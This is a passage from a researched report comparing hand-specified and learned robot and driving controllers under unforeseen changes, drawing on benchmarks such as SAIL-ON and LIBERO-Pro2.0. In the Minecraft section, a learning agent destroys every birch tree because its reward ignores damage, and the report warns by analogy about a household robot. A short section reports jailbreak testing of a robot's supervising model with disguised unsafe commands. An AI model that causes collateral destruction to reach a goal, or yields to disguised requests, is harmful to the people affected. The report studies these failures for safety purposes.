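Unlike Shakey, which was hand-specified, Waymo's driver uses learning for perception, prediction and a good part of planning. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*, a company post from December 2025, describes a large neural network that combines sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car. A separate layer checks the path before the car follows it. People still specify other parts of the system, such as detailed maps and the weather and roads in which the cars may operate. Remote staff can also respond when a car requests help with a confusing scene, although Waymo stresses that the car remains in control. The crash rate therefore reflects the whole system, including the remote staff.

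Tesla has gone further towards a fully learned system. It said in its 2024 release notes that version 12 of Full Self-Driving, the driving software in its consumer cars, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets with a single neural network trained on millions of video clips. If learning alone solved the problem of unforeseen conditions, the effect should be visible in Tesla's record.

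Federal investigations suggest that Tesla's learned driving software still fails in unfamiliar conditions. NHTSA opened one investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. These crashes are textbook cases of distribution shift. The agency opened another in October 2025 over cars that had run red lights or driven into oncoming lanes, based on 58 incident reports, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. It began investigating the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times.

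Those 58 reports can't give a rate comparable to Waymo's, because they came from a fleet of nearly three million cars whose owners are supposed to supervise the software. An owner who brakes in time usually prevents both the crash and the report, while one who isn't watching may let a small error become a serious crash. Tesla's cars also drive in almost any town and on any kind of road, while Waymo chooses its areas and maps them in advance.

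Tesla relies on cameras, which sun and fog can blind, whereas Waymo also uses radar and laser sensors. A Tesla that hits someone in fog may have failed because its network was trained on too little fog, or because no controller could have found the person in those images. The red-light cases look more like a problem with learning, since a programmer would have written a rule to stop, though that rule would help only if the software had detected the red light. Comparing the two companies therefore does not isolate the effect of learning, because they also differ in sensors, supervision, maps and roads, and because Waymo's system is itself largely learned.

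Waymo's school-bus recall comes closer to showing which part of the system caused the failure, because the company changed its software while the cars and roads stayed the same. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo's cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature began to cause this recall's problem only after an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

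The new prediction method was probably a trained network, though the filing doesn't specify this, and the feature for priority vehicles looks like a design decision. The two together caused the violations. Waymo's repair in November 2025 made the cars prioritize waiting for the bus over getting out of its way, but didn't change the prediction method. The repair apparently didn't remove every cause, since Austin's school district listed at least five violations after Waymo had assured it that the software was fixed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the repair had failed, because most of the known violations had happened after it.

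## Experiments that change the rules on planning agents

Experimenters can change one rule of a simulated world without warning and measure how well an agent copes, whereas in Waymo's school-bus case the software changed while the roads stayed the same. The largest set of such experiments on planning agents came from SAIL-ON, a programme that DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023. According to DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page, the military was interested because AI systems adapted poorly to an adversary's surprise moves, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain.

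### The SAIL-ON trials

Ten teams built agents for the programme, and six other teams devised the changes and kept them secret. Holder and colleagues describe the procedure as follows.

1. The agent starts with a good model of a normal task, such as playing Monopoly or balancing a pole. The evaluators also prepare a baseline agent that has no means of adapting.
2. Both agents perform the normal task several times.
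3. At an unannounced point, the evaluators change the task.
4. The evaluators record how well each agent performs from then on, and when the agent under test reports a change.

By the end of the programme, each agent had to deal with eight kinds of change in three simulated domains and a military one. Holder and colleagues illustrate the changes with examples from chess.

| What changes | Example |
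|---|---|
| Objects | the board has more columns |
| Agents | the opponent uses a new opening |
| Actions | the opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | capturing a piece also costs the player a piece |
| Environment | every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | a player must capture one piece of each type to win |
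| Events | captured pieces return after a delay |

Most of these rule changes can cause the types of failure seen in real robots. A new kind of object can be a missing category, pieces that move by themselves are unmodelled dynamics, and a player who forgets that captured pieces return has a stale belief. Wrong recovery has no row because it is a fault in the agent's response.

### Reaction and improvement

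Two ratios measure how well an agent copes. If $P_a$ is the performance of the agent under test and $P_b$ that of the baseline, then

$$\text{reaction} = \frac{P_a^{\text{after}}}{P_b^{\text{before}}}, \qquad \text{improvement} = \frac{P_a^{\text{after}}}{P_a^{\text{after}} + P_b^{\text{after}}}.$$

Suppose the baseline wins 80 of 100 games before the change and 30 of 100 afterwards, while the agent under test wins 60 of 100 afterwards. The reaction score is 60/80, or 0.75, so the agent wins three quarters as many games as the baseline did before the change. The improvement score is 60/90, or 0.67, where 0.5 would mean that the agent did no better than the baseline. The improvement score can mislead on its own, because if the baseline wins nothing after the change, an agent that wins a single game gets a perfect 1.

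The programme also calculated both ratios for the first tenth of the games after the change, the more relevant period for safety. If the agent in the example won one of its first ten games and 59 of the other 90, its overall reaction score would still be 0.75, but its initial score would be 0.125.

The programme found that agents' recovery did not depend directly on how accurately they detected a change. Some agents hardly lost any performance because their methods didn't rely on the detail that had changed. Identifying the kind of change didn't help agents adapt much either. Holder and colleagues add that nobody found a way to predict how hard a change would be, and that people still did better than the tested AI agents on altered levels of Angry Birds, a video game about launching birds at pigs.

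Robots still need to detect changes, because a robot that notices one can slow down or call a person before it has learned how to cope. Noticing a change does not by itself affect an agent's game score.

### How HYDRA repairs its model

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes HYDRA, a planning agent that DARPA funded through its SAIL-ON program. HYDRA's model is written in PDDL+, an extension of the standard planning notation that can describe changes that happen without any action by the agent, such as a ball falling. HYDRA can change some of the numbers in its rules, whereas Shakey's monitor, PLANEX, could replace a failed plan but not correct the rules behind it.

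1. HYDRA combines what it observes with background assumptions, such as the strength of gravity, and makes a plan.
2. It carries out the plan and records the states that follow.
3. It simulates the same plan in its model and compares the predicted states with the recorded ones.
4. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it searches for a change to the model that would have predicted the record better. Each step of the search raises or lowers one number by a fixed amount, and the search favours short repairs.
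5. It uses the repaired model for the next attempt.

The measure of difference is an inconsistency score,

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \gamma^i\,\lVert s_i - \hat s_i\rVert,$$

where $s_i$ is the observed state at step $i$, $\hat s_i$ the predicted one, and $n$ the length of the record. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, because small errors accumulate over time even when the model is essentially right. The designers set the threshold by hand for each task.

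### A cart ten times as heavy

CartPole++ is a simulated task in which a pole stands on a cart. The agent pushes the cart in any of four directions and must keep the pole upright for four seconds (200 steps). Mohan and colleagues increased the cart's mass from 1 kg to 10 kg.

A simplified calculation shows how the score reflects this. Suppose the agent pushes in one direction with a force of 10 newtons for five steps, the pole weighs 0.1 kg and moves with the cart, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The model predicts an acceleration of 10/1.1, or about 9.1 m/s², but the heavier cart accelerates at only 10/10.1, or about 1.0 m/s². After a tenth of a second, the cart is 4 cm short of its predicted position. Counting only the cart's position, $C$ is about 0.012, which is above the threshold of 0.009 for this task.

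HYDRA then tries changing the numbers on its list, which include the cart's mass, the push force, gravity and the length of the pole. In one repair from the experiment, it added 9 kg to the cart's mass and changed nothing else, which was exactly right and left an inconsistency of 0.0068. A version of the search that changes only one number per repair took 1.3 seconds on average, compared with 19 seconds for the general version.

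The threshold also determines how accurate a repair has to be. In the five-step example, raising the mass to only 2 kg would reduce $C$ to about 0.005, and the search would stop while the modelled cart was still far too light. Longer records give the search more data. Mohan and colleagues report that HYDRA sometimes repaired its model several times, getting closer to the true mass each time.

A repaired model can also predict the motion well for the wrong reason. In the simplified calculation, lowering the push force to 1 newton fits almost as well as raising the mass to 10 kg, because the acceleration depends on the ratio of the two. Åström identified the same problem in adaptive controllers, where many pairs of gains could fit the same data. In the full task, the swinging pole helps to distinguish the two explanations, because it moves a light cart more than a heavy one. A robot that wrongly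 lowered the force might still balance the pole, but its model would underestimate the energy of a collision by a factor of ten.

### Planners against a learned controller

Mohan and colleagues tested planners with and without repair against a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns by trial and error which action earns the most reward. One copy of the network stayed fixed after training and the other kept learning. The table gives the share of the maximum reward that each one earned.

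| Agent | Before the change | Just after it | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| planner without repair | near 100% | about 40% | no recovery |
| planner with repair | near 100% | about 40% | near 100%, in as few as 6 attempts |
| fixed network | near 100% | about 20% | no recovery |
| network that kept learning | near 100% | about 20% | about 40% after 300 attempts |

This is strong evidence that repairing one number in a written model can be much faster than retraining a network, but weaker evidence about learned controllers in general. HYDRA's designers had included the cart's mass in its list of numbers that might need changing, whereas the network had trained only with the normal cart. A fairer comparison would use a network trained with carts of many masses, as OpenAI trained its robot hand in simulations with varied physics. Mohan and colleagues also chose changes that they expected HYDRA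 to handle, so the results don't show what share of all possible changes it could handle.

The planner's initial loss isn't smaller for every change, either. When the experimenters doubled the force of each push, the planner immediately lost 80 to 90% of its reward. With repair, it estimated the new force at 20 or 21 newtons (the correct value was 20) and recovered within a couple of attempts. When they quadrupled the force, the planner's first repair was sometimes wrong and took further attempts to correct.

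At about twice normal gravity, HYDRA performed almost as well as before and made no repairs. At about eight times normal gravity, no controller could have kept the pole up, but HYDRA kept searching for a repair. In a physical robot, that could be a wrong recovery, since the robot should stop when the task is impossible.

### Adding a learner to a planner

Some changes require the agent to act in a new way, which it can't do just by adjusting a number. *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds* (Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that combines a planner with reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. The agent's task is to make a pogo stick in a world based on the video game Minecraft by cutting wood, collecting rubber and trading with other characters.

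If an action has only some of its expected effects, the agent updates the action's description and makes a new plan. If nothing happens, it can repeat the action, look for a missing precondition (such as holding a tool), or try other actions it knows. As a last resort, it learns a new way to achieve the missing effect, earning a reward when it reaches a state from which the planner can finish the task.

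Goel and colleagues designed four changes to require learning. With these changes, the planner alone made the pogo stick in 0 to 5% of attempts, and the combined agent made it in 10 to 59%. The improvement was much smaller in a broader test with 288 changes, 72 of which the evaluators hid from the developers. That test also included a neural network that watched for unusual behaviour by other characters. A detection counts as correct if the agent reports a change after it happens and not before.

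| Version | Changes correctly detected | Pogo stick made |
|---|---|---|
| planner | 83.3% | 64.4% |
| planner and behaviour network | 86.1% | 64.0% |
| planner and learner | 84.7% | 66.6% |
| all three | 88.7% | 61.9% |

The version that detected changes best did worst at the task. Goel and colleagues think the learner's experiments altered how other characters behaved, and that the behaviour network flagged this behaviour as new, which prompted more exploration. They ran each version only once, so chance may explain some of these small differences. Still, the table fits SAIL-ON's lesson about detection. In one episode, a rival character began to mine diamonds first, which could have left none for the agent, but the agent succeeded without detecting the change because its planner already happened to mine diamonds early.

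The most worrying result for safety was scored as a success. In this test, the evaluators added birch trees, which yield no rubber. The planner lacked this information, so it succeeded only if it happened to choose an oak. The learner cut down every birch, leaving only oaks for the planner to choose. Its reward depended on reaching a state from which a plan would work and included no penalty for damage along the way. With a similar reward, a household robot that kept failing to lift one kind of glass might learn to get rid of those glasses.

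### Changes the model cannot express

HYDRA can repair only the numbers on a list its designers wrote. For Science Birds, a research version of Angry Birds, the list includes gravity, the birds' launch speed and the pigs' resistance to damage, but not wind. If a steady headwind made every bird fall short, HYDRA might raise its model's value for gravity until the model also predicted short shots. Its aim could then improve, but it would miss again when the wind changed direction.

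The agent may also fail to detect such a change. One of HYDRA's monitors compares the agent's actual reward with the expected reward. When the change was a storm that pushed the birds, this monitor distinguished changed games from normal ones hardly better than chance. Another monitor checks for unknown objects, but it classified a new orange bird as an ordinary red one. That mistake was harmless because the game remained playable, but a robot that mistook a new kind of battery for a tin can might start a fire.

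Goel and colleagues write that the way an agent represents the world puts a "hard limit" on what it can capture, and their own agent can't form new categories of things. Mohan and colleagues hope to let HYDRA add and remove preconditions, effects and whole actions. HYDRA could then handle more kinds of change, but the number of possible repairs would grow enormously, and many could fit a short record of observations equally well. A language model could suggest which repairs to try first, as in Xiao and colleagues' burger-heating robot.

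### When a failed attempt costs something

When the pole falls in CartPole++, the attempt ends and the next one starts with the pole upright. HYDRA relies on being able to fail, because it repairs its model only after an attempt ends. Recovering within six attempts is impressive for a game but would be unacceptable for a robot that lifts patients. Goel and colleagues warn that where actions are irreversible, their learner could make the task impossible to complete while exploring.

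Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, applied HYDRA to a detailed military simulator in which aircraft attack ground targets. One possible surprise is a protected site so close to a target that attacking the target destroys the site too. HYDRA's repair works as designed, but it starts only after a report that such a site has been destroyed. HYDRA then works out which target the site was near, so that it can avoid the same mistake in the next battle.

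Comparing predicted and observed states is probably more useful for safety than repairing the model. In the simplified cart example, the score from this comparison crossed the threshold within a tenth of a second, so a robot that calculated it continuously could slow down long before it identified what had changed. (Learned controllers can also have warning signals, though they work differently.) A real robot would take longer to raise the alarm, because worn wheels and noisy sensors would force engineers to set a higher threshold than in CartPole++, where the score is zero when nothing has changed. HYDRA also assumes a single, lasting change, which is doubtful outside a simulator. A wet floor, for example, may dry before the robot has finished adjusting to it.

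Another advantage of a written model is that people can read repairs to it. An engineer who sees that a robot has added 9 kg to the cart's mass in its model can weigh the cart and, if the change is wrong, reject it before other robots adopt it. Nobody could check the deep Q-network's adjustments that way, because they are spread over hundreds of thousands of numbers with no individual meaning.

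## Experiments that change the conditions on learned robot controllers

The deep Q-network that HYDRA outperformed had trained with one simulated cart. Vision-language-action models train on far more data, and some now control robots in factories. In a pilot that Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, a humanoid running the company's Gemini Robotics 2.5 model took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and arranged them in trays on live production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). The head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said the models lost very little performance in the move to the factory after a few weeks of extra training. The models have improved quickly. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* described robots running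 the previous version as slow and clumsy at the most fiddly tasks.

The brackets lay loose, so the robot had to handle a new arrangement every time, which Shakey could not have done. But the parts, the trays and the job stayed the same. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* also claims that the model adapts to unfamiliar situations on the fly, and a success rate from one prepared job can't show whether it does. To test that claim, researchers have to change the conditions deliberately. They run most of these experiments in simulation, where a controller can fail thousands of times without breaking anything.

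### Forty-two changes to a tabletop

LIBERO is a standard set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects around a table. Many controllers now score above 90% on it. The benchmark *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026) tests 17 controllers on eight of these tasks, such as putting a book in the back compartment of a desk caddy, and repeats the tasks with 42 kinds of change. Twenty-two of the changes are in place before the robot starts, such as a moved object, a shifted camera or a constant delay in the commands. The other 20 happen during the task. For example, an object may shift as the gripper approaches it. The researchers watched more than 82 hours of video to check that each changed task was still possible.

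Of the 17 controllers, 12 are ordinary vision-language-action models, two had extra training meant to make them robust, and three are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will develop. The table gives the success rates of five of the controllers.

| Controller | No change | Changes before the task | Changes during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |
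| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| FastWAM (world-action) | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| LingBot-VA (world-action) | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |

All 17 controllers did worse under both kinds of change. On average, they lost 32 percentage points when the change was made before the task and 26.5 when it was made during the task. A controller's score in ordinary conditions poorly predicted how much it would lose. For example, FastWAM scored 4.5 points higher than π0.5 when nothing changed, but almost 11 points lower when something was changed beforehand.

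These averages weight every kind of change about equally, so they don't predict how often a robot would fail in a real kitchen, where the light changes every day and the camera may never move.

### Reaching for an object that has gone

In one task, controllers were instructed to pick up a can of alphabet soup and put it in a basket. When the experimenters removed the can, controllers still made the grasping motion. When the can stood somewhere new, they still moved to its usual place in the training scenes. When meaningless text replaced the instruction, they made nearly the same movements.

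*LIBERO-Pro2.0* cautions that these observations don't prove that the controllers had memorized their movements. A second benchmark, *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), makes that explanation more likely. It tests six controllers while interfering with their camera images. The controllers succeeded 81 to 93% of the time when the target object was partly or completely covered in the images, but only 16 to 72% of the time when the gripper or the points of contact were covered. They also handled lookalike objects well but failed when another object stood in the target's usual place. They therefore seem to have used the cameras mainly to guide the gripper and relied largely on training to locate the object.

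A robot that grasps at an empty table only wastes time, but one that picks up whatever is in the usual place could hand somebody a knife instead of a spoon.

### Freezing the camera image

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also includes a test of whether a controller makes use of what the camera shows after a change. Just before the change, the experimenters freeze the image for about an eighth of the task's normal length, then compare success with that of runs in which the image stays live. A frozen image can do harm even when nothing changes, so the score subtracts that effect:

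$$G = B_1 - B_0, \qquad B = S_{\text{live}} - S_{\text{frozen}}.$$

Here $S$ is the success rate and $B$ is the benefit of live images over frozen ones. The subscripts 1 and 0 mark runs with and without the change. A positive score means live images help more with the change than without it.

When the target moves while the gripper approaches, OpenVLA-OFT, a faster relative of OpenVLA, succeeds in 5.4% of runs with live images and in none with frozen ones. When the target stays still, the figures are 97.1% and 45.6%. The score is the gain from live images when the target moves minus the gain when it stays still, which is 5.4 − 51.5, or −46.1 points. Most scores in the test are negative, partly because of how the score is calculated. A controller that succeeds in 5.4% of runs with live images can't gain more than 5.4 points from them, so any change that makes a controller fail in most runs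 also makes its score very low.

The success rates behind the scores are more useful. With an obstacle in its path, π0.5 succeeded in 21% of runs with live images and 41% with frozen ones. For Cosmos Policy, another world-action model, the figures were 9% and 50%. Both did better when they could not see the obstacle, perhaps because the unfamiliar object disrupted a movement that would otherwise have worked. The score doesn't record whether the arm hit the obstacle on its way, which a safety engineer would want to know.

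The result was the opposite when the experimenters put the carried object back on the table partway through, as if it had been dropped. π0.5 still finished the task in 65% of runs with live images but in only 19% with frozen ones, a score of +40.7. Nobody had written a rule for picking up a dropped object, and the controller evidently does more than replay a recorded movement.

These controllers plan a short batch of movements from each image, and taking new images more often didn't reliably help. Over five difficult changes in conditions, the average success rate was 21.6% when they carried out the whole batch before taking a new image, 24.1% with half the batch, and 19.2% with an eighth.

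### Mild changes and ruinous ones

The next table shows how unevenly the changes affect π0.5.

| Change | Success of π0.5 |
|---|---|
| new texture on the table | 94% |
| reworded instruction | 93% |
| object in a different colour | 93% |
| different lighting during the task | 92% |
| target moves during the approach | 50% |
| added objects that restrict the path | 18% |
| constant delay or changed control rate | 1% |
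| camera in a different position | 0% |

Changes of appearance mostly do little harm, while changes to how the camera image relates to the robot's movement can be disastrous. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports the same order for six controllers, with changes to the camera and the robot lowering success the most. But their average success with a changed camera was still 58%. The result must depend heavily on how far the experimenters move the camera, so the 0% can't be treated as a fixed property of π0.5.

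Losing a camera can also make a learned controller fail. In simulations reported in *MolmoSpaces* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 2% of runs with its wrist camera covered and in 20% with the outside camera covered. A hand-specified system can fail with a covered camera too, but its engineers can at least program it to detect the missing image and stop.

Different controllers have different weak points. LingBot-VA, which has the best average for changes made during the task, succeeded 87% of the time with altered timing and 89% with a restricted path. But it recovered from a dropped object only about 1% of the time, compared with 65% for π0.5. Noise and blur in the images hardly affected π0.5, while FastWAM's success rate fell to about 10%. An engineer who replaces one network with another therefore has to repeat the tests.

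Measured success fell further when two changes were combined. π0.5 succeeded 70% of the time with only a tighter opening and 92.5% with only a new object colour. If those failures were independent, it would succeed about 65% of the time with both changes, but the measured rate was 12.5%. Four other controllers scored between 9 and 13%. That similarity is suspicious, because 12.5% is exactly one task in eight. The combined change may have made the other seven tasks nearly impossible for any controller, and in that case the result is weak evidence about the controllers.

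### When the world model is learned

A planner can use a learned world model much as STRIPS used its operators, but it carries out only the start of the best plan before planning again. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on a simulated task in which a round pusher slides a T-shaped block to a target.

In the version of the task used to test visual changes, LeWM and PLDM each succeeded 50.8% of the time with the usual colours and shapes, and the third network, DINO-WM, succeeded 20% of the time. This version was evidently harder even without visual changes, since the same networks reached 78 to 94% in the study's standard test. Changing the background colour reduced success to 6% for LeWM and PLDM and 10% for DINO-WM. Changing the block's colour reduced it to 22% for LeWM and 18% for PLDM. Changing the pusher's shape halved LeWM's success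 rate but didn't affect PLDM's.

The colour of the background does not affect how a block slides. An engineer writing the model by hand would have left it out, so it could not have caused the planner to go wrong.

Maes and colleagues tested whether a robot could protect itself by comparing the network's predictions with what happens and stopping when the error grows. They tested LeWM and PLDM at four levels of unfamiliarity, with 256 runs at each. The errors grew as the scenes became less familiar, but successful and failed runs had largely overlapping errors, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch most failures would also stop many runs that were going well. The errors probably overlap because they count everything in the network's description of the scene, including details that don't matter for the task. HYDRA's inconsistency score worked better with the heavy cart partly because its designers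 had chosen which quantities to compare.

Prediction error can still reveal a large, sudden change. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming the Unseen*, trained a controller for a real robot arm together with a network that predicts the next observations. Their alarm is

$$D(t) = \lVert O_{\text{real}}(t) - O_{\text{pred}}(t)\rVert^2,$$

the squared distance between the observed scene and the predicted one, both in the network's internal code. When somebody moves an object and $D$ passes a threshold, the robot halts. A separate program measures how far the object has moved, and the robot shifts its hand by that amount. It then carries on from its own predictions, ignoring the camera until it has dealt with the object. Success with displaced objects was 83.3%, compared with 3.3% without the predictions. The method assumes that the object comes to rest, and it relies on hand-written rules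 for when each part of the task is finished.

### Unfamiliar places and changed rules

A learned world model can fail because its inputs are unfamiliar or because the world now follows different rules. Ghosh (July 2026) tried to separate these causes in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*. The study's networks predict what happens in small simulated worlds, such as a corridor too narrow for two agents to pass each other. The training data came from expert agents, with between 1% and 99% of their actions replaced by random ones.

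Ghosh then ran the trained networks in altered worlds and divided each network's error by its error in the layout it had trained on. In rearranged layouts, the ratio was 1.9 for networks trained with the fewest random actions and 5.3 for those trained with the most. When Ghosh changed only the rule for how moves affect the state, the ratio stayed at about 1.0. Ghosh concludes that unfamiliar positions cause the increase in error and that the learned dynamics are sound.

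The first half of that conclusion is fairly convincing, although a network with small errors in its own layout gets a larger ratio for the same error in another layout. The second half is doubtful because a network trained under the old rule was given no information about the new one. If its predictions were as good as before, the new rule can hardly have affected the moves in the test.

Changing a rule that affects every move can make a learned controller fail most of the time. In *Library of Hands*, Ahmad, Ying and colleagues (2026) rotated a robot's commands by 90 degrees, so that "forward" moved it sideways. Remounting a camera can have the same effect. The success rate of the planner using LeWM fell from 77.5% to 7.8%. The network's model of how objects move was still correct, but it predicted the wrong direction for each command.

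Ahmad and colleagues repair this without retraining. After each short series of movements, their program searches for the action that would best explain the difference between two camera images, according to the network. It compares this with the command the planner sent and fits an equation,

$$u_k = M c_{k-d} + b,$$

in which $c$ is the command, $u$ the action that reaches the robot, $M$ a rotation or other linear change, $d$ a delay and $b$ a constant offset. The planner then allows for the fitted change. The program also stores each equation in case the same set-up returns. Over three simulated tasks with changing set-ups, success rose from 28.6% to 62.3%, and the method cost only 0.6 points when nothing changed. This is a form of adaptive control, with its usual limit. It can fit any turn or delay within its range, but the equation has no term for a motor that ignores small commands.

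### Which of the failures are new

All five types of failure occur in learned controllers, though a missing category is harder to identify in a network that has no list of categories. The closest case to a missing category in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* comes from two grocery tasks. When a different-looking version of the product replaced the usual one, 15 of the 17 controllers never succeeded. One of the other two succeeded 75% of the time, so the task was possible.

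False defaults are common. The soup can's usual place acts as a default that the controller learned in training, rather than one an engineer wrote down. Controllers can also learn defaults about the state of objects. In *LIBERO-VPro*, success fell to between 37 and 46% when a normally open container was closed or an object lay in an unusual pose. A hand-written planner with "container is open" as a precondition would have searched for an action to open it, provided its sensors detected that the lid was closed.

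For a learned controller, an outdated image is the counterpart of a stale belief in a hand-specified world model. When one of two cameras showed outdated images, the six controllers in the same benchmark succeeded in only 17 to 35% of runs, even though the other camera was up to date. The turned commands and the constant delay are cases of unmodelled dynamics.

A recovery method that helps one controller can harm another. LIBERO-Pro2.0 tested having robots pause after a disturbance, which raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four controllers but lowered it by 16 for OpenVLA-OFT. When only the lighting changed, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 94% of the time if it carried on and 49% if it paused. The gains for the other four would probably be smaller in a real kitchen. After the pause they did about as well as in undisturbed runs, even when the target had moved, which suggests that the disturbance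 was often over by the time they resumed. Replaying a recorded movement lowered average success for all five controllers.

Dependence on an irrelevant background is largely a new kind of failure. A patterned floor could have confused Shakey's vision software, but the floor's colour could not affect the planner's reasoning about what a push does, as it can in a learned world model. Moving without a meaningful instruction is also new, since STRIPS, Shakey's planner, could not start planning until it had a goal it could interpret. The robot also cannot detect most of these failures, because an ordinary vision-language-action model makes no separate prediction to compare with the result.

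### Results from real robots

Tests on physical robots are much smaller, but they support the same conclusion. *LIBERO-VPro* reports 200 trials on a real arm with π0.5 and one world-action model. Missing camera views, contradictory views and objects in unfamiliar places badly affected both controllers. The effect of outdated images varied with the task and the model.

Lighting may matter more on real robots than in simulation. In *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026), a controller's grasp success rate fell from its usual 75% to 50% under green light. Only 20 grasps were tested under that light, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), ACT, an older type of controller, fell from 18% success in familiar conditions to 8% in unfamiliar ones, but its success rate was already too low to fall by much.

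*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports trials with a camera position not used in training. A controller trained on images from several other positions succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts at a task that required careful alignment with a headphone stand. Extra training to choose the same action from different views raised this to 14 of 30. The same method succeeded in all 30 attempts at moving a laptop lid, a larger object whose hinge constrains its movement. Success therefore depends on the precision a task requires as well as the size of the change.

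### Tests that measure harm

Nearly all these experiments count only completed tasks, so in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* a robot that knocks over an obstacle can still get full marks.

Google has published some results that measure safety more directly. Gemini Robotics 2.5 includes a method for avoiding hazards by checking the robot's reasoning while it acts. Infobae reports that safe completion of tasks rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. This is the right kind of measure, but without the starting rates, the increases don't show how often the robot still acts unsafely. A rise of 43% could mean that safe completion went from 30% to 43% of tasks, or from 65% to 93%.

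Another of Google's tests, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, uses hundreds of commands that disguise an unsafe request. Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of the time, compared with 82% for an earlier model. This is a large improvement in resistance to deliberate misuse, but it has little bearing on whether a robot will notice a child's hand when nobody is trying to trick it.

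Timing is also useful to measure. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports a test of finding the right moment in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee. The model was right 91.3% of the time, with an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. A second is long enough to overfill a cup, so a test like this could penalize a late stop more than an early one.

### How much broader training data helps

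The best evidence that more varied data narrows the gap comes from *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, which retrained π0.5 on only 800 recordings of changed scenes and 800 ordinary ones. On tasks that were not part of the retraining, average success across five kinds of change rose from 47.9% to 70.1%.

The gains behind this average varied widely, however. With obstacles in the path, success rose from 20 to 96%. In the other four families it rose by only about 9 points on average, and with a changed camera position it reached just 21%. The tests also used the same kinds of change as the retraining. The controller had therefore learned to handle known changes in new tasks, but the experiment didn't test it on a kind of change left out of the retraining.

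One comparison suggests that training on more varied scenes might not help. OpenVLA-OFT+, which had trained on changed scenes from an earlier benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, averaged 59.2% under changes made before the task, while a version trained only on ordinary LIBERO scenes averaged 59.3%. The extra variety made no overall difference, even though LIBERO-Plus also includes changes of camera position.

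Varied training can work well when it covers the property that changes. Changing the lighting had little effect in *MolmoSpaces*, probably because the developers had artificially altered the training images. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) describes real-robot training that concentrates on conditions near the limit of what the controller can handle. With a new tablecloth and dimmer light from one side, the robot completed tasks from starting positions outside the region covered by its 50 demonstrations.

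The training data also needs the right kind of variety. In Ghosh's experiments, including more random actions cut prediction errors by up to a factor of 100 when agents behaved in unfamiliar ways, but the advantage did not carry over to new layouts. Gathering such data can also be dangerous. Random actions are harmless in a simulated corridor, but Ghosh advises against applying them uniformly to real machines without a separate safety layer.

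The broadest benchmark, LIBERO-Pro2.0, leaves out conditions including weight and friction, so its results can't show how any of the 17 controllers would handle a heavier book or a wet cover. It also represents a dropped object by placing it back on the table, without simulating the fall.

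## Same-task comparisons and combined designs

Benchmarks such as LIBERO-Pro2.0 compare learned controllers only with one another. To find out whether a planner would have coped better, researchers have to test both kinds of system on the same task. Few have done this, and most of them built one of the systems they compared. Almost all the systems classed as hand-specified in these comparisons also use neural networks to recognize objects.

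### Replugging a cable

*Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at the chip maker Analog Devices moved from a hand-designed controller to a learned one. Their first robot followed a hand-designed sequence to plug six connectors into a test board designed by NIST, the American standards institute. The software located the board by its printed markers, matched the connectors to engineering drawings, worked out each one's orientation and lowered it into its socket. If a connector didn't go in, the arm moved it in a small spiral, guided by force readings, until it did. This worked under controlled conditions but was sensitive to lighting, and even a similar connector with a different number of contacts required recalibration and reprogramming.

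The second robot had to pull a fibre-optic connector out of a rack, brush it against a cleaning pad and plug it back in. It learned from demonstrations in which people steered the arm through each of the three phases about 100 times. The best version, with one camera on the wrist and another watching the scene, scored 76%, compared with 36% for a version with only the wrist camera. But the score counts a successful grasp as half the job. The versions with more than a single wrist image grasped the connector in 88 to 98% of attempts, so the best one must have finished the whole job in 26 to 31 of its 48 attempts.

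It also failed when somebody removed a red plastic block that had been in the background during the demonstrations but had nothing to do with the connector. Changing whether a cable on the arm hung loose or was tied down had the same effect. The engineers cropped the camera images to the work area and fitted pulleys that returned the cable to the same position every time. These repairs are sensible, but like SRI's dark baseboards, they adapt the surroundings to the robot.

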